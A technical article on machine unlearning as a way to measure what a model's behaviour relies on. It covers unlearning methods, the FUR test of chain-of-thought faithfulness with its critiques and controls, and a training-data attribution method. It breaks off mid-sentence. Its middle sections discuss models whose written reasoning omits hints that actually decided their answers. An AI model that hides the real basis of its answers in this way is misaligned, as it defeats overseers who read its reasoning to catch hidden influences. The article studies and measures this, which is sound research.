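# Machine unlearning as a way to measure what a model's behaviour relies on

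## What unlearning is and how it becomes a measurement

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen information. Most current work concerns large language models, which produce text by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, which determine those probabilities. A fact such as an author's birthplace has no single location among the parameters where it can be looked up. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a model with a database, where an operator can find a record and delete it. A training example can't be deleted this way once its effects have spread through the parameters.

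Interest in unlearning came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and since about 2016 researchers and policymakers have looked to unlearning as a way to honour such requests without discarding a model that also learned from thousands of other people's data. Concerns about copyright and dangerous knowledge added to that interest. Researchers later began using unlearning to interpret models. They make a model unlearn one piece of information, check whether some behaviour changes, and infer whether the behaviour depended on that information. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes one such use, calls unlearning in this role an "epistemic probe", and notes that the earlier literature had concentrated on compliance and safety.

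### The retrained reference

The forget set is the collection of examples or facts that the model should lose. The surest way to obtain a model without them is to take the original training data, strike out the forget set, and train again from the beginning. The result is the retrained reference, which papers also call the oracle, gold or retain model. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define exact unlearning by comparison with it. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the forget set, $A$ the training procedure with all its random choices, and $\theta_u$ the parameters after unlearning. Unlearning is exact when

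$$\theta_u \quad\text{and}\quad A(D \setminus D_f)$$

have the same probability distribution. Agreement on a list of test questions falls short of this.

The definition concerns distributions because two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, measured the difference. They taught small open models a set of invented facts, trained reference models that never saw the forget set, and then repeated the reference training. For nine facts in ten, the score changed by no more than 0.93 nats (natural-log units), a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A retrained reference is therefore only one sample of the models that training could have produced, and a gap of that size between it and an unlearned model is weak evidence of bad unlearning.

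Retraining a large language model takes as much computation as training it did, and a researcher who wants to test fifty facts separately needs fifty new models. Some schemes organise the original training so that only part of it needs repeating, but as Bogen and colleagues point out, they cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Practical methods adjust the finished model's parameters with a short burst of further training. They try to match the retrained model, usually without proof of how close they come. Most also use a retain set, a set of examples that helps keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged during unlearning. It may be a sample of the remaining training data or a stand-in such as text from Wikipedia.

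Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the "Task of Fictitious Unlearning", a test case in which the reference takes little compute to make. They had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 imaginary authors, then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on the full set. Because the authors do not exist, the models can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning, so making a reference only requires repeating it without the 2, 10 or 20 authors in the forget set. The benchmark scores each forget question by a truth ratio, the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one. It then applies a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's ratios resemble the reference's. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

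### Four methods and what they do to a model

A model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is near zero when the probability of the right answer is near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

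Gradient ascent runs this procedure backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. The algorithm takes a batch of forget examples, computes how probable the model finds each answer, shifts the parameters so that the answers become less probable, and repeats. Nothing in the formula provides a stopping point. A logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can always fall further, and the push on an answer stays strong after the answer has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome "catastrophic collapse": the model loses its general usefulness and produces gibberish. When they used gradient ascent to forget 1% of TOFU, the model came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply.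 They found no pattern that would tell a user in advance when to stop.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Maini and colleagues write its loss as the ordinary loss on the retain set $D_r$ minus the ordinary loss on the forget set:

$$L_{GD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

For every forget example, the algorithm draws one retain example at random. It lowers the probability of the forget answer and trains on the retain example in the usual way. This helps preserve what the retain set covers, but other knowledge is protected only by chance. The forget term is still unbounded, so it can still outweigh the retain term, and Zhang and colleagues saw this combination collapse as well.

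Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, puts a brake on the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. They dropped the better answer and treated each forget example as a worse answer with no partner:

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

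Here $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model before unlearning, and $\beta$ sets how soon the brake bites. The gradient turns out to be that of gradient ascent, with each example multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{ref}^{\beta}}.$$

At first the two probabilities are equal, $W$ is 1, and the method behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability has a weight of 0.18, and at a hundredth the weight is 0.02. Examples that the model has largely stopped producing therefore contribute little to the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this reduction in weight disappears and the method becomes gradient ascent again. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified logistic regression model, the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent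 but only logarithmically under NPO. In practice, users add a retain term to NPO too. With one, NPO was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison that could forget 10% of TOFU convincingly while leaving the model largely useful.

Representation misdirection, abbreviated RMU, leaves the answers alone and interferes with the processing that leads to them. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed the method to strip models of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The user picks a layer, draws one random direction $u$, and fixes a length $c$. Training then moves the layer's activations $h_\theta(x)$ on forget text towards the meaningless point $c\,u$, and holds the activations on retain text where they were in the original model:

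$$L_{RMU}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{ref}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. When the model reads forget text, the later layers receive noise instead of usable input, and the answer gets worse. Li and colleagues conceded that a method confined to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

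### Removal and suppression

The difference between removal and suppression matters for measurement. Removal leaves the information in no recoverable form in the model, while suppression stops the model from expressing information it still holds. An output filter is the clearest case of suppression, because it leaves the parameters untouched. Methods that retrain the parameters are harder to classify, and the literature classifies them inconsistently. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, sort methods by their designers' intent and list gradient ascent under removal. Yang and Yeung sort them by result and classify both gradient ascent and NPO as suppression.

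The result is the better guide for drawing inferences from unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that gradient ascent and NPO overshoot, making the forget answers much less probable than the retrained reference does. A model that has never read about an author will still sometimes guess the author's birthplace correctly, because nothing in its training makes the true answer especially unlikely. Models unlearned by gradient ascent or NPO had a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) of about 5 to 7 from the reference. The divergence was about 2 to 4 for methods that steered the model's predictions back towards those it made before learning the facts. *Position* (2026) argues that "machine unlearning" has become an overused label for work that actually lowers the likelihood of certain outputs, confuses the model on certain inputs, trains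 it to refuse, or filters its output.

Suppression may be enough for a company that wants its chatbot to stop reciting a phone number, but it isn't enough for a researcher measuring reliance, because a behaviour can still depend on information that the model no longer states. This risk is real. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), for example, found that unlearning barely altered the activations in the first two-thirds of a model's layers.

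### The measurement, step by step

A behaviour relies on some information if it would change were that information, and nothing else, absent. Unlearning offers a way to test this:

1. Choose the information. This takes more care than it seems to, because a model may be able to work out a missing fact from others. Yang proposes unlearning a whole "forget-closure", which for a theorem would include its paraphrases and the lemmas that lead to it.
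2. Unlearn it, and keep a copy of the original model.
3. Check the unlearning. Efficacy is how far the model's expression of the target fell, and the check should include wordings that the unlearning did not train on, since Yang and Yeung found models that matched the reference on the trained wordings and still held the facts under others. Specificity is how far everything else stayed the same. If either is poor, the comparison that follows has little meaning.
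4. Put the same questions to the original and the unlearned model. The change in behaviour is the reading.
5. Infer reliance if the behaviour changed. If it did not, the result is a null reading, which needs more caution.

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) follows this order to test whether the reasoning a model writes out matches what its answers depend on.

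A little algebra shows where such a measurement can go wrong. Let $B(M)$ be a score for the behaviour in the original model, $B(M_u)$ the score after unlearning, and $B(M^*)$ the score in an ideal model that lacks the target information and differs in no other way. Reliance is $B(M) - B(M^*)$. The reading is $B(M) - B(M_u)$, and so

$$\text{reading} = \text{reliance} + \big[B(M^*) - B(M_u)\big].$$

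The bracketed term is the error from imperfect unlearning. Collateral damage that lowers the score makes the measurement too large, and information that survives unlearning makes it too small.

In an invented example, a model has learned that the botanist Ilse Maren was born in Tromsø, a city in the far north of Norway. When asked whether Maren was born north of the Arctic Circle, it answers yes with a probability of 0.90. To find out whether that answer relies on the birthplace, a researcher makes the model unlearn that Maren was born in Tromsø.

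| Question, with the answer scored | Original model | Unlearned model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Maren born? (Tromsø) | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Is Tromsø north of the Arctic Circle? (yes) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| What did Maren study? (mosses) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Was Maren born north of the Arctic Circle? (yes) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The target answer fell from 0.80 to 0.04, an efficacy of 95%. The model's knowledge of geography and its other knowledge of Maren hardly changed, so specificity looks good. The behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0.55, a measured reliance of 0.35, and the researcher infers that the answer relied on the birthplace. The last column would normally be unknown. If it were available and used as a proxy for the ideal model, reliance would be 0.30, and the remaining 0.05 would be error from an unlearning method that removed slightly too much.

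Slightly different results would not support the inference. If the probability that Tromsø lies north of the Arctic Circle had also dropped to 0.60, the fall in the behaviour might reflect damage to the model's knowledge of geography rather than the loss of Maren's birthplace. If the behaviour had stayed at 0.88, the model might have been inferring the northern location from another fact, such as Maren's schooling in Tromsø, or the unlearning might only have stopped it from naming the city while the birthplace still influenced its answers to other questions.

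### Stored, used, or caused by the data

Even a clean reading invites more than one conclusion, and the conclusions need different evidence.

One claim is about training data, that a particular article about Maren caused the model to answer yes. The retrained reference for that article shows what the model would have answered without it, up to the randomness of training. The result can differ from the result for the claim about the fact. If a second article also gives the birthplace, retraining without the first may change nothing, even though the model uses the birthplace every time. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation. The model CommonCanvas had no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training data but can still produce the character, because people's own photographs contained him. Unlearning a fact regardless of its source therefore doesn't test whether any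 single document caused the behaviour.

A weaker claim is that the model stores the birthplace. The reading adds little evidence for this, because the original model already named Tromsø with a probability of 0.80. The question did not mention the city, so the information must have come from the parameters. Storing the birthplace also does not imply using it. A model could store it and still answer the Arctic question by guessing from a Norwegian-sounding name, in which case perfectly removing the birthplace would not change the answer.

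The procedure is designed to test the claim that the behaviour uses the fact, and this claim places the strictest requirements on the unlearning. The unlearning must remove the information from the computation behind the answer and leave intact everything else that computation needs. In the invented case, the relevant control is the question about Tromsø's latitude, because a model that derived its answer from Maren's birthplace would also need to know the latitude. The control about mosses is much less informative, because a model could keep everything it knew about Maren's research and still lose the geography its answer depended on.

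## Unlearning reasoning steps to test a model's stated reasoning

When a user tells a language model to think step by step, the model writes a chain of thought before its answer. This text looks like an account of how the model reached the answer, and people who supervise AI systems would like to rely on it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. An unfaithful one might be a plausible justification for an answer the model had already settled on. Testing faithfulness therefore partly involves checking whether the model relies on the information in each step, that is, whether its answer would change if it lacked that information.

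### Contextual and parametric faithfulness

Most earlier tests edit the text of the reasoning. In one that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023, a second model inserts a mistake into one step, and the tester checks whether the answer changes. Tutek and colleagues give an example from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. The question is whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Llama-3-8B wrote that Eminem is a skilled rapper but not necessarily good at maths. In the corrupted step, he is a talented mathematician but not necessarily good at rapping.

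The edit changes the text the model reads but not its parameters. The model still has the information that Eminem is a rapper, and Tutek and colleagues argue that it can recover this fact while producing its answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the chain, or it may have corrected the error. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have followed the false text instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

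They conclude that such tests measure contextual faithfulness, which is how much the answer depends on the written chain. Parametric faithfulness is how well the chain matches the information in the parameters that the model uses to answer. Measuring it requires changing the parameters and keeping the chain out of the prompt. A chain can have either property without the other. A model that can multiply two long numbers only by writing out the steps depends heavily on those steps, though its parameters don't contain the completed working. Another model may have a fact stored in its parameters, use it to answer, and also write it in the chain without the written copy affecting the answer.

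### From a written step to a changed answer

Tutek and colleagues built on this argument a method called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR). The model first answers each multiple-choice question twice, once after writing a chain of thought and once directly. FUR scores only the questions where the two answers agree, because the researchers think that only then can one say the model reasons the same way in both conditions. Agreement is weak evidence of that, because each question has so few options. The restriction also removes every question where writing the chain changed the answer.

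A program then splits the chain into sentences and treats each as a step. For each step, the researchers return to the original model, unlearn only that step, and ask it for the direct answer again.

The unlearning method is NPO with an added term that holds the model's predictions steady on a retain set. For a step $r_i$ the loss is

$$L(\theta) = L_{NPO}(\theta; r_i) + \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

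where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $D_r$ contains four steps from the chains for other questions. Only content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and numbers) count towards the loss. Before the researchers added this restriction, unlearning often destroyed the model's ability to write out reasoning at all. Training also updates just one weight matrix per layer, the second of two in the layer's feed-forward block, because earlier work had found that this matrix acts as a store for facts. It makes five updates, which the researchers call iterations.

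They set NPO's parameter $\beta$ to 0.1, so the method reduces a text's weight only slightly as the text becomes less probable. Under NPO's weight formula, a text that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability still gets a weight of 0.89, compared with 0.18 at $\beta = 1$. Over five updates the method therefore behaves much like gradient ascent, and damage is limited mainly by the learning rate (the size of each update), the small number of updates and the retain term.

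To check the unlearning, the researchers compute the probability of the step given the question and the earlier steps, and see how far it has fallen. For a step of $T$ tokens they define

$$p_M(r_i) = \frac{1}{T}\prod_{j} p_M(r_{i,j}\mid \text{question},\, r_{<i},\, r_{i,<j}), \qquad E^{(i)} = 1-\frac{p_{M^{(i)}}(r_i)}{p_M(r_i)},$$

where $M^{(i)}$ is the model after unlearning step $i$ and $E^{(i)}$ is the efficacy. They do not aim for an efficacy of 1, because a model that gives an ordinary sentence zero probability is likely to have lost some of its fluency. Specificity is the share of 20 held-out questions $D_s$ from the same dataset on which the answer stays the same:

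$$S = \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{k} \mathbb{1}\big[y_k = y_k^{*}\big].$$

Here $y_k$ and $y_k^*$ are the answers before and after unlearning, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For each model and dataset, the researchers picked the learning rate with the highest efficacy among those whose specificity rounded to at least 95%, which allows one changed answer in 20.

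FUR has two scores. The hard score applies to a whole chain and equals 1 if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. The soft score applies to a single step and records how much probability the original answer $y$ lost:

$$\text{ff}_{hard} = \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, r_i : y \neq y^{(i)}\big], \qquad \text{ff}_{soft}^{(i)} = p(y\mid M) - p(y\mid M^{(i)}).$$

### What the first experiments found

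Tutek and colleagues ran FUR on four fairly small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini), using about 230 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were StrategyQA; ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which contain school science questions; and Sports, which asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The version they published in November 2025 adds a fifth dataset.

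Average efficacy ranged from 19% for Phi-3 on StrategyQA to 72% for Mistral on OpenbookQA. Specificity was between 95% and 99.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by at most 0.3 points in the sample of chains the researchers checked. Unlearning a single step changed the answer 8% to 32% of the time. By the hard score, the share of faithful chains ranged from 22% for Phi-3 to 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, both on StrategyQA.

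In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, FUR changed more answers than inserted mistakes did. Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests underestimate faithfulness. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the rates also depend on the strength of each intervention. A higher learning rate would have raised the rate for FUR, and a more blatant mistake might have raised the rate for inserted mistakes.

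They also asked 15 graduate students familiar with language technology to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated only weakly with the soft score (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.27 after they excluded steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely. They take this as evidence that the steps a model uses differ from the steps people find convincing. Noise in the soft score or in the ratings, which came from one person per step, would also lower the correlation.

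In a further analysis, GPT-4o-mini compared the chains that models wrote before and after unlearning, and judged that they supported different answers in 67 to 94% of cases. Tutek and colleagues took this as a sign that unlearning had affected the model deeply. But they had first selected cases in which the unlearned model gave the same new answer with and without a chain. A model that has already switched to another answer will usually write a chain that supports it, whatever caused the switch.

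Tutek and colleagues regard the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness. When no answer changes, the unlearning may have missed the relevant information, the model may have had another way to reach the same answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. In the first two cases, faithful chains go uncounted, so the true rate should be higher than the measured one. This argument holds if answers change only because the model lost the information in the step, a condition the researchers state themselves.

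### Could side effects produce the same results?

One piece of evidence for the condition is a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy and the share of chains with a changed answer. The more strongly a step was unlearned, the more often the answer changed, and Tutek and colleagues infer that the chains are generally faithful. Each point in the correlation is an average over 30 questions for one model, one dataset and one learning rate. A higher learning rate unlearns the step more thoroughly and also does more damage elsewhere. Their results for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA show both effects:

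| Learning rate | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Chains with a changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 4.6 | 99.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.000005 | 16.0 | 98.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.00001 | 39.4 | 94.8 | 33.3 |
| 0.00003 | 69.5 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| 0.0001 | 80.6 | 59.5 | 96.7 |

At the highest rate, unlearning one sentence changed the answers to two in five unrelated questions, so answer changes would have become more frequent down the last column even if no reasoning chain had been faithful.

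For Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge, a higher learning rate raised efficacy from 3.6% to 34.4% and the share of changed chains from 7% to 53%, while specificity fell only from 100% to 99.4%. General damage that also shows on the held-out questions can therefore explain little of the rise. Damage concentrated on the question under test could still explain it. Unlearning trains the model to make the next sentence less likely after reading that question, so its behaviour may shift more there than elsewhere.

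The hard score also gives side effects several chances to change the answer. Suppose that unlearning one step changes an answer by accident with probability $1-S$, and that a chain has $k$ independent steps. The probability of at least one accidental change is

$$1 - S^{k}.$$

At 98% specificity and five steps, this is about 10%, and at 95% specificity it is about 23%. The chains in the four datasets averaged between 6.2 and 8.5 steps. With eight steps, the figures are about 15% and 34%.

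These figures are rough. They assume that the tested question is exactly as easy to disturb as the average held-out question, and that every change on a held-out question is an accident. In Sports, many questions draw on the same facts, so some of those changes may be legitimate consequences of unlearning the step. The figures also assume that steps act independently, which is doubtful. Unlearning a single step changed Llama-3-8B's answer on ARC-Challenge about 20% of the time. With nearly eight independent steps per chain, at least one step would have changed the answer in about 82% of chains, but the actual figure was 40%. The changes are therefore concentrated in certain questions, where many steps change the answer, while in others no step does. If accidental changes are concentrated in the same way, they add up more slowly than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the same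 2% of questions change under any disturbance, the figure stays at 2% however long the chain is.

A direct check is to unlearn a step unrelated to the question. The appendices of the four-dataset version report results for every learning rate and for individual steps, but no such control. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They repeated FUR on the same datasets, then replaced each target step with a sentence from another chain, similar in length and sharing as few content words as possible. In a second control, they shuffled the words of the real step, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. Their results for Llama-3-8B appear below, beside the accidental rate that $1-S^k$ predicts from Tutek and colleagues' reported specificities and chain lengths.

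| Dataset | Real step (%) | Irrelevant step (%) | Shuffled words (%) | Predicted by $1-S^k$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 | 13 |
| OpenbookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 17 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 11 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 31 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 18 |

Unlearning irrelevant sentences changed about three-fifths as many answers as unlearning the real steps. In one case the model had said that eyeglasses are the best example of an object that refracts light, and it changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose. The formula roughly predicts the size of the effect but underestimates it on three of the four datasets. One likely reason, which Mitsuhashi and colleagues mention, is that the hard score counts a change after any of the five updates, so each step has more than one chance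 to change the answer. They also found that the rates for real and irrelevant steps both rise with the length of the chain, as they would if accidental changes accumulated.

The control's efficacy on the real step was only 11% of the original method's, so its answer changes did not come from unlearning that step. Specificity mostly stayed above 95%. A FUR experiment can therefore pass both its standard checks and still produce many answer changes unrelated to the step's content.

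Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control rate from the original rate, which leaves 14 percentage points for Llama-3-8B. If side effects and reliance act independently, subtraction slightly underestimates reliance, because some chains would have changed for both reasons. The corrected estimate is $(0.363-0.221)/(1-0.221)$, or about 18%. The control may also overstate the side effects. An out-of-place sentence starts with a low probability, and the gradient of a log probability tends to be larger for unlikely words. Unlearning such a sentence may therefore disturb the model more than unlearning a natural next sentence does. Mitsuhashi and colleagues concede that some sentences may change the parameters more than others.

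Results vary considerably for other model sizes. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning the real steps changed 67.6% of chains, and unlearning irrelevant ones changed 45.6%. On Sports the two rates were almost equal, at 63.1% and 62.5%. That model had scored exactly 50% on Sports when answering directly, which is chance level, and answers that are close to guesses change easily. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, the averages were 22.8% and 20.9%, and on StrategyQA unlearning irrelevant steps changed more answers than unlearning real ones. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that losing one fact matters less to larger models because they have more alternative routes to an answer. However, they reused the 8B model's learning rate, and a poorly matched rate could have produced the same result.

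Given the control results, the claim that the hard score is a lower bound on the true rate of faithfulness does not hold. Missed information and second routes lower the score, but side effects raise it, by a large amount for these models, so the raw score could be above or below the true rate. The difference in score between real and irrelevant steps is better evidence, and for the two smaller models it suggests some reliance on the stated steps.

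### Chains that hide a hint

Much of the case against trusting chains of thought comes from a different test, which adds a hint to the prompt, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its chain never mentions the professor, the test counts the chain as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, December 2025) repeated this test with three small models, three datasets and three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, a tag in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in worked examples. Across all combinations, at least 80% of the chains that ended in the hinted answer failed the test.

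They then ran FUR on the chains that had failed the hint test, with the hint still in the prompt. Across all hints and datasets, of the chains that FUR could score, 304 of 400 from Llama-3.2-3B passed (76%), as did 94 of 122 from Llama-3-8B (77%) and 809 of 3,155 from Gemma-3-4B (26%). FUR could score only 122 of Llama-3-8B's 2,503 failed chains, mainly because the hints led that model to write many empty or broken chains.

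A chain can fail the hint test and still pass FUR. The hint test checks whether the chain mentions one particular influence, while FUR checks whether at least one of the stated steps matters. A chain can state two facts that the answer relies on and leave out the professor's hint that decided it. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain incomplete and argue that researchers should not call it unfaithful. But for someone reading chains to catch hidden influences, the omission may be the failure that matters, and passing FUR does not make up for it.

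Side effects also make the pass rates hard to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava tested only questions on which a hint had been enough to change the answer, and those answers may be unusually easy to change again. They chose the learning rates on prompts without hints. On ordinary questions, unlearning irrelevant steps had already changed 46% of Llama-3.2-3B's chains, so only an irrelevant-step control on the hinted prompts could show how much of the 76% reflects the stated reasoning. Gemma's low rate may reflect its reliance on hints. It followed them far more often than Llama-3.2-3B did, adopting the answer in the metadata tag on 2,282 of 2,376 questions in one dataset. With the hint still in the prompt, Gemma can reach the same answer after losing any stated fact, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that it hadn't used that fact.

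Zaman and Srivastava also compared FUR with a contextual test, Filler Tokens, which replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, 302 of 745 chains (41%) passed Filler Tokens, while 76% of the chains that FUR could score passed FUR. They conclude that no single metric fully captures faithfulness. Much of the disagreement follows from how the two tests are defined. FUR covers only questions on which the model gives the same answer without a chain. Replacing the chain with dots should rarely change the answer to those questions, so their chains will nearly always fail Filler Tokens.

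Their counts fit this explanation closely. FUR had to exclude 345 of Llama-3.2-3B's 745 chains, close to the 302 that passed Filler Tokens. For Gemma on StrategyQA, FUR excluded none of the chains with the professor hint and 27 of those with black squares, and the same numbers passed Filler Tokens. The two tests largely cover different questions, because Filler Tokens detects chains whose text the model needs and FUR examines chains whose text it can do without.

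Zaman and Srivastava have separate evidence that chains which omit a hint still affect the answer. They took the chain $c_h$ that a model wrote with the hint in its prompt, placed it after the original question $x$ without the hint, and measured how the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer changed:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big],$$

where $c$ is the chain written without the hint. With the professor hint, the effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The chain had carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning it. This result needs no unlearning and so owes nothing to its side effects, but it concerns contextual faithfulness. It leaves open whether the facts stated in the chain correspond to anything the model uses when it answers directly.

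### Training for one kind of faithfulness

If contextual and parametric tests measure a common property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework they built called FaithMATE. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question from each of three models, scored them with one faithfulness metric, and picked the best and the worst. They then trained each model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and compared its scores on the other metrics with those of the original model. The questions came from OpenbookQA and LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles.

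For the parametric metric, they replaced FUR's hard score with the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. Longer chains no longer score higher just because they have more steps where unlearning could change the answer by accident, but each accidental change still raises the score.

Training on a contextual metric raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Five of the eight failures came from Gemma-3-4B on LogiQA. Training on the parametric metric raised contextual scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenbookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The LogiQA count leaves out one version of Llama-3.1-8B, for which four of the five contextual scores fell. Including it would make the count 24 of 30, the same as on OpenbookQA. The gains were modest. On OpenbookQA, direct training on the parametric metric raised its score by about 0.05 on average, from starting values between 0.14 and 0.22. Training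 on Filler Tokens produced 83% of that gain, and training on inserted mistakes produced about a fifth.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness are positively linked, and they recommend the parametric metric as the more reliable training target. The scores do tend to rise together, but several things could cause this. Accuracy on OpenbookQA rose by six to eight points on average, so the training improved the models in ways that had little to do with faithfulness. On LogiQA, accuracy hardly moved and most faithfulness scores still rose, so better accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Training on random chains would show how much of the gain comes from this kind of training in general.

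Parametric training may also have made the models' answers less stable. A model with less stable answers would score higher on every test that rewards a changed answer, whether the test involves unlearning a step, inserting a mistake or deleting the chain. One contextual metric in the study instead rewards the model for keeping its answer when the chain is rephrased. If parametric training only made answers fragile, this score should get worse. On OpenbookQA it got worse in four of six cases, which made up four of the six failures on that dataset. On LogiQA it improved in four of the five cases that Sun and colleagues counted. The evidence is mixed, and general fragility may explain part of the link, at least on OpenbookQA.

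Sun and colleagues say that they measure how far the metrics agree and do not verify that any of them is valid. Agreement doesn't establish validity, because two metrics may share a source of error, and disagreement is just as hard to interpret when the metrics measure different things. To test whether FUR detects reliance, researchers would need reasoning chains for which they already know which facts the model used.

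FUR is also slow. On one A100 graphics processor, it took about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for Filler Tokens. Sun and colleagues add that it is poorly suited to mathematics and programming, because the content words include numbers and symbols that appear in many other problems. Making a model less likely to write "7" does not erase a particular step in a calculation, and it may disrupt unrelated sums. Tutek and colleagues chose text questions partly because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. The problem of multiplication on paper also applies to mathematics questions. When the model needs its written working to reach the right answer, the answer it gives without that working will often be different, and FUR will exclude the question.

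## Unlearning to trace training data and to find what an ability depends on

FUR is hard to validate because no one can train a model that lacks one reasoning step and is otherwise the same. Training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data affected a model's output, has a clearer standard for comparison, which is a model retrained without that data. Retraining takes too much compute for routine use, but a few runs on small models are enough to check whether unlearning gives the same answer.

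### Tracing a behaviour to whole datasets

Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, replaced the retraining with gradient ascent. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a dataset $Z$ contributed to a model's toxic output. Their method, UnTrac, unlearns $Z$ from the trained model and then measures the loss on a test set $Z'$ of toxic sentences. If the loss has risen, the model now finds those sentences less probable, and $Z$ counts as having contributed. The estimated influence is

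$$I(Z', Z) = \sum_{z'\in Z'} \big[L(z',\theta_T) - L(z',\theta_0)\big],$$

where $\theta_0$ is the trained model and $\theta_T$ the model after $T$ steps of unlearning. The true influence has the same formula, with the retrained reference in place of $\theta_T$. Isonuma and Titov trained their references for as many steps as the original, so other data filled the gap that $Z$ left. Otherwise, removing a large dataset would also have shortened the training, and large datasets would have looked influential for that reason alone.

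UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for every training dataset. The inverse version, UnTrac-Inv, needs only one. It unlearns the test examples and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. The swap is possible because a small gradient-ascent step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$ changes the loss on another example $z'$ by about

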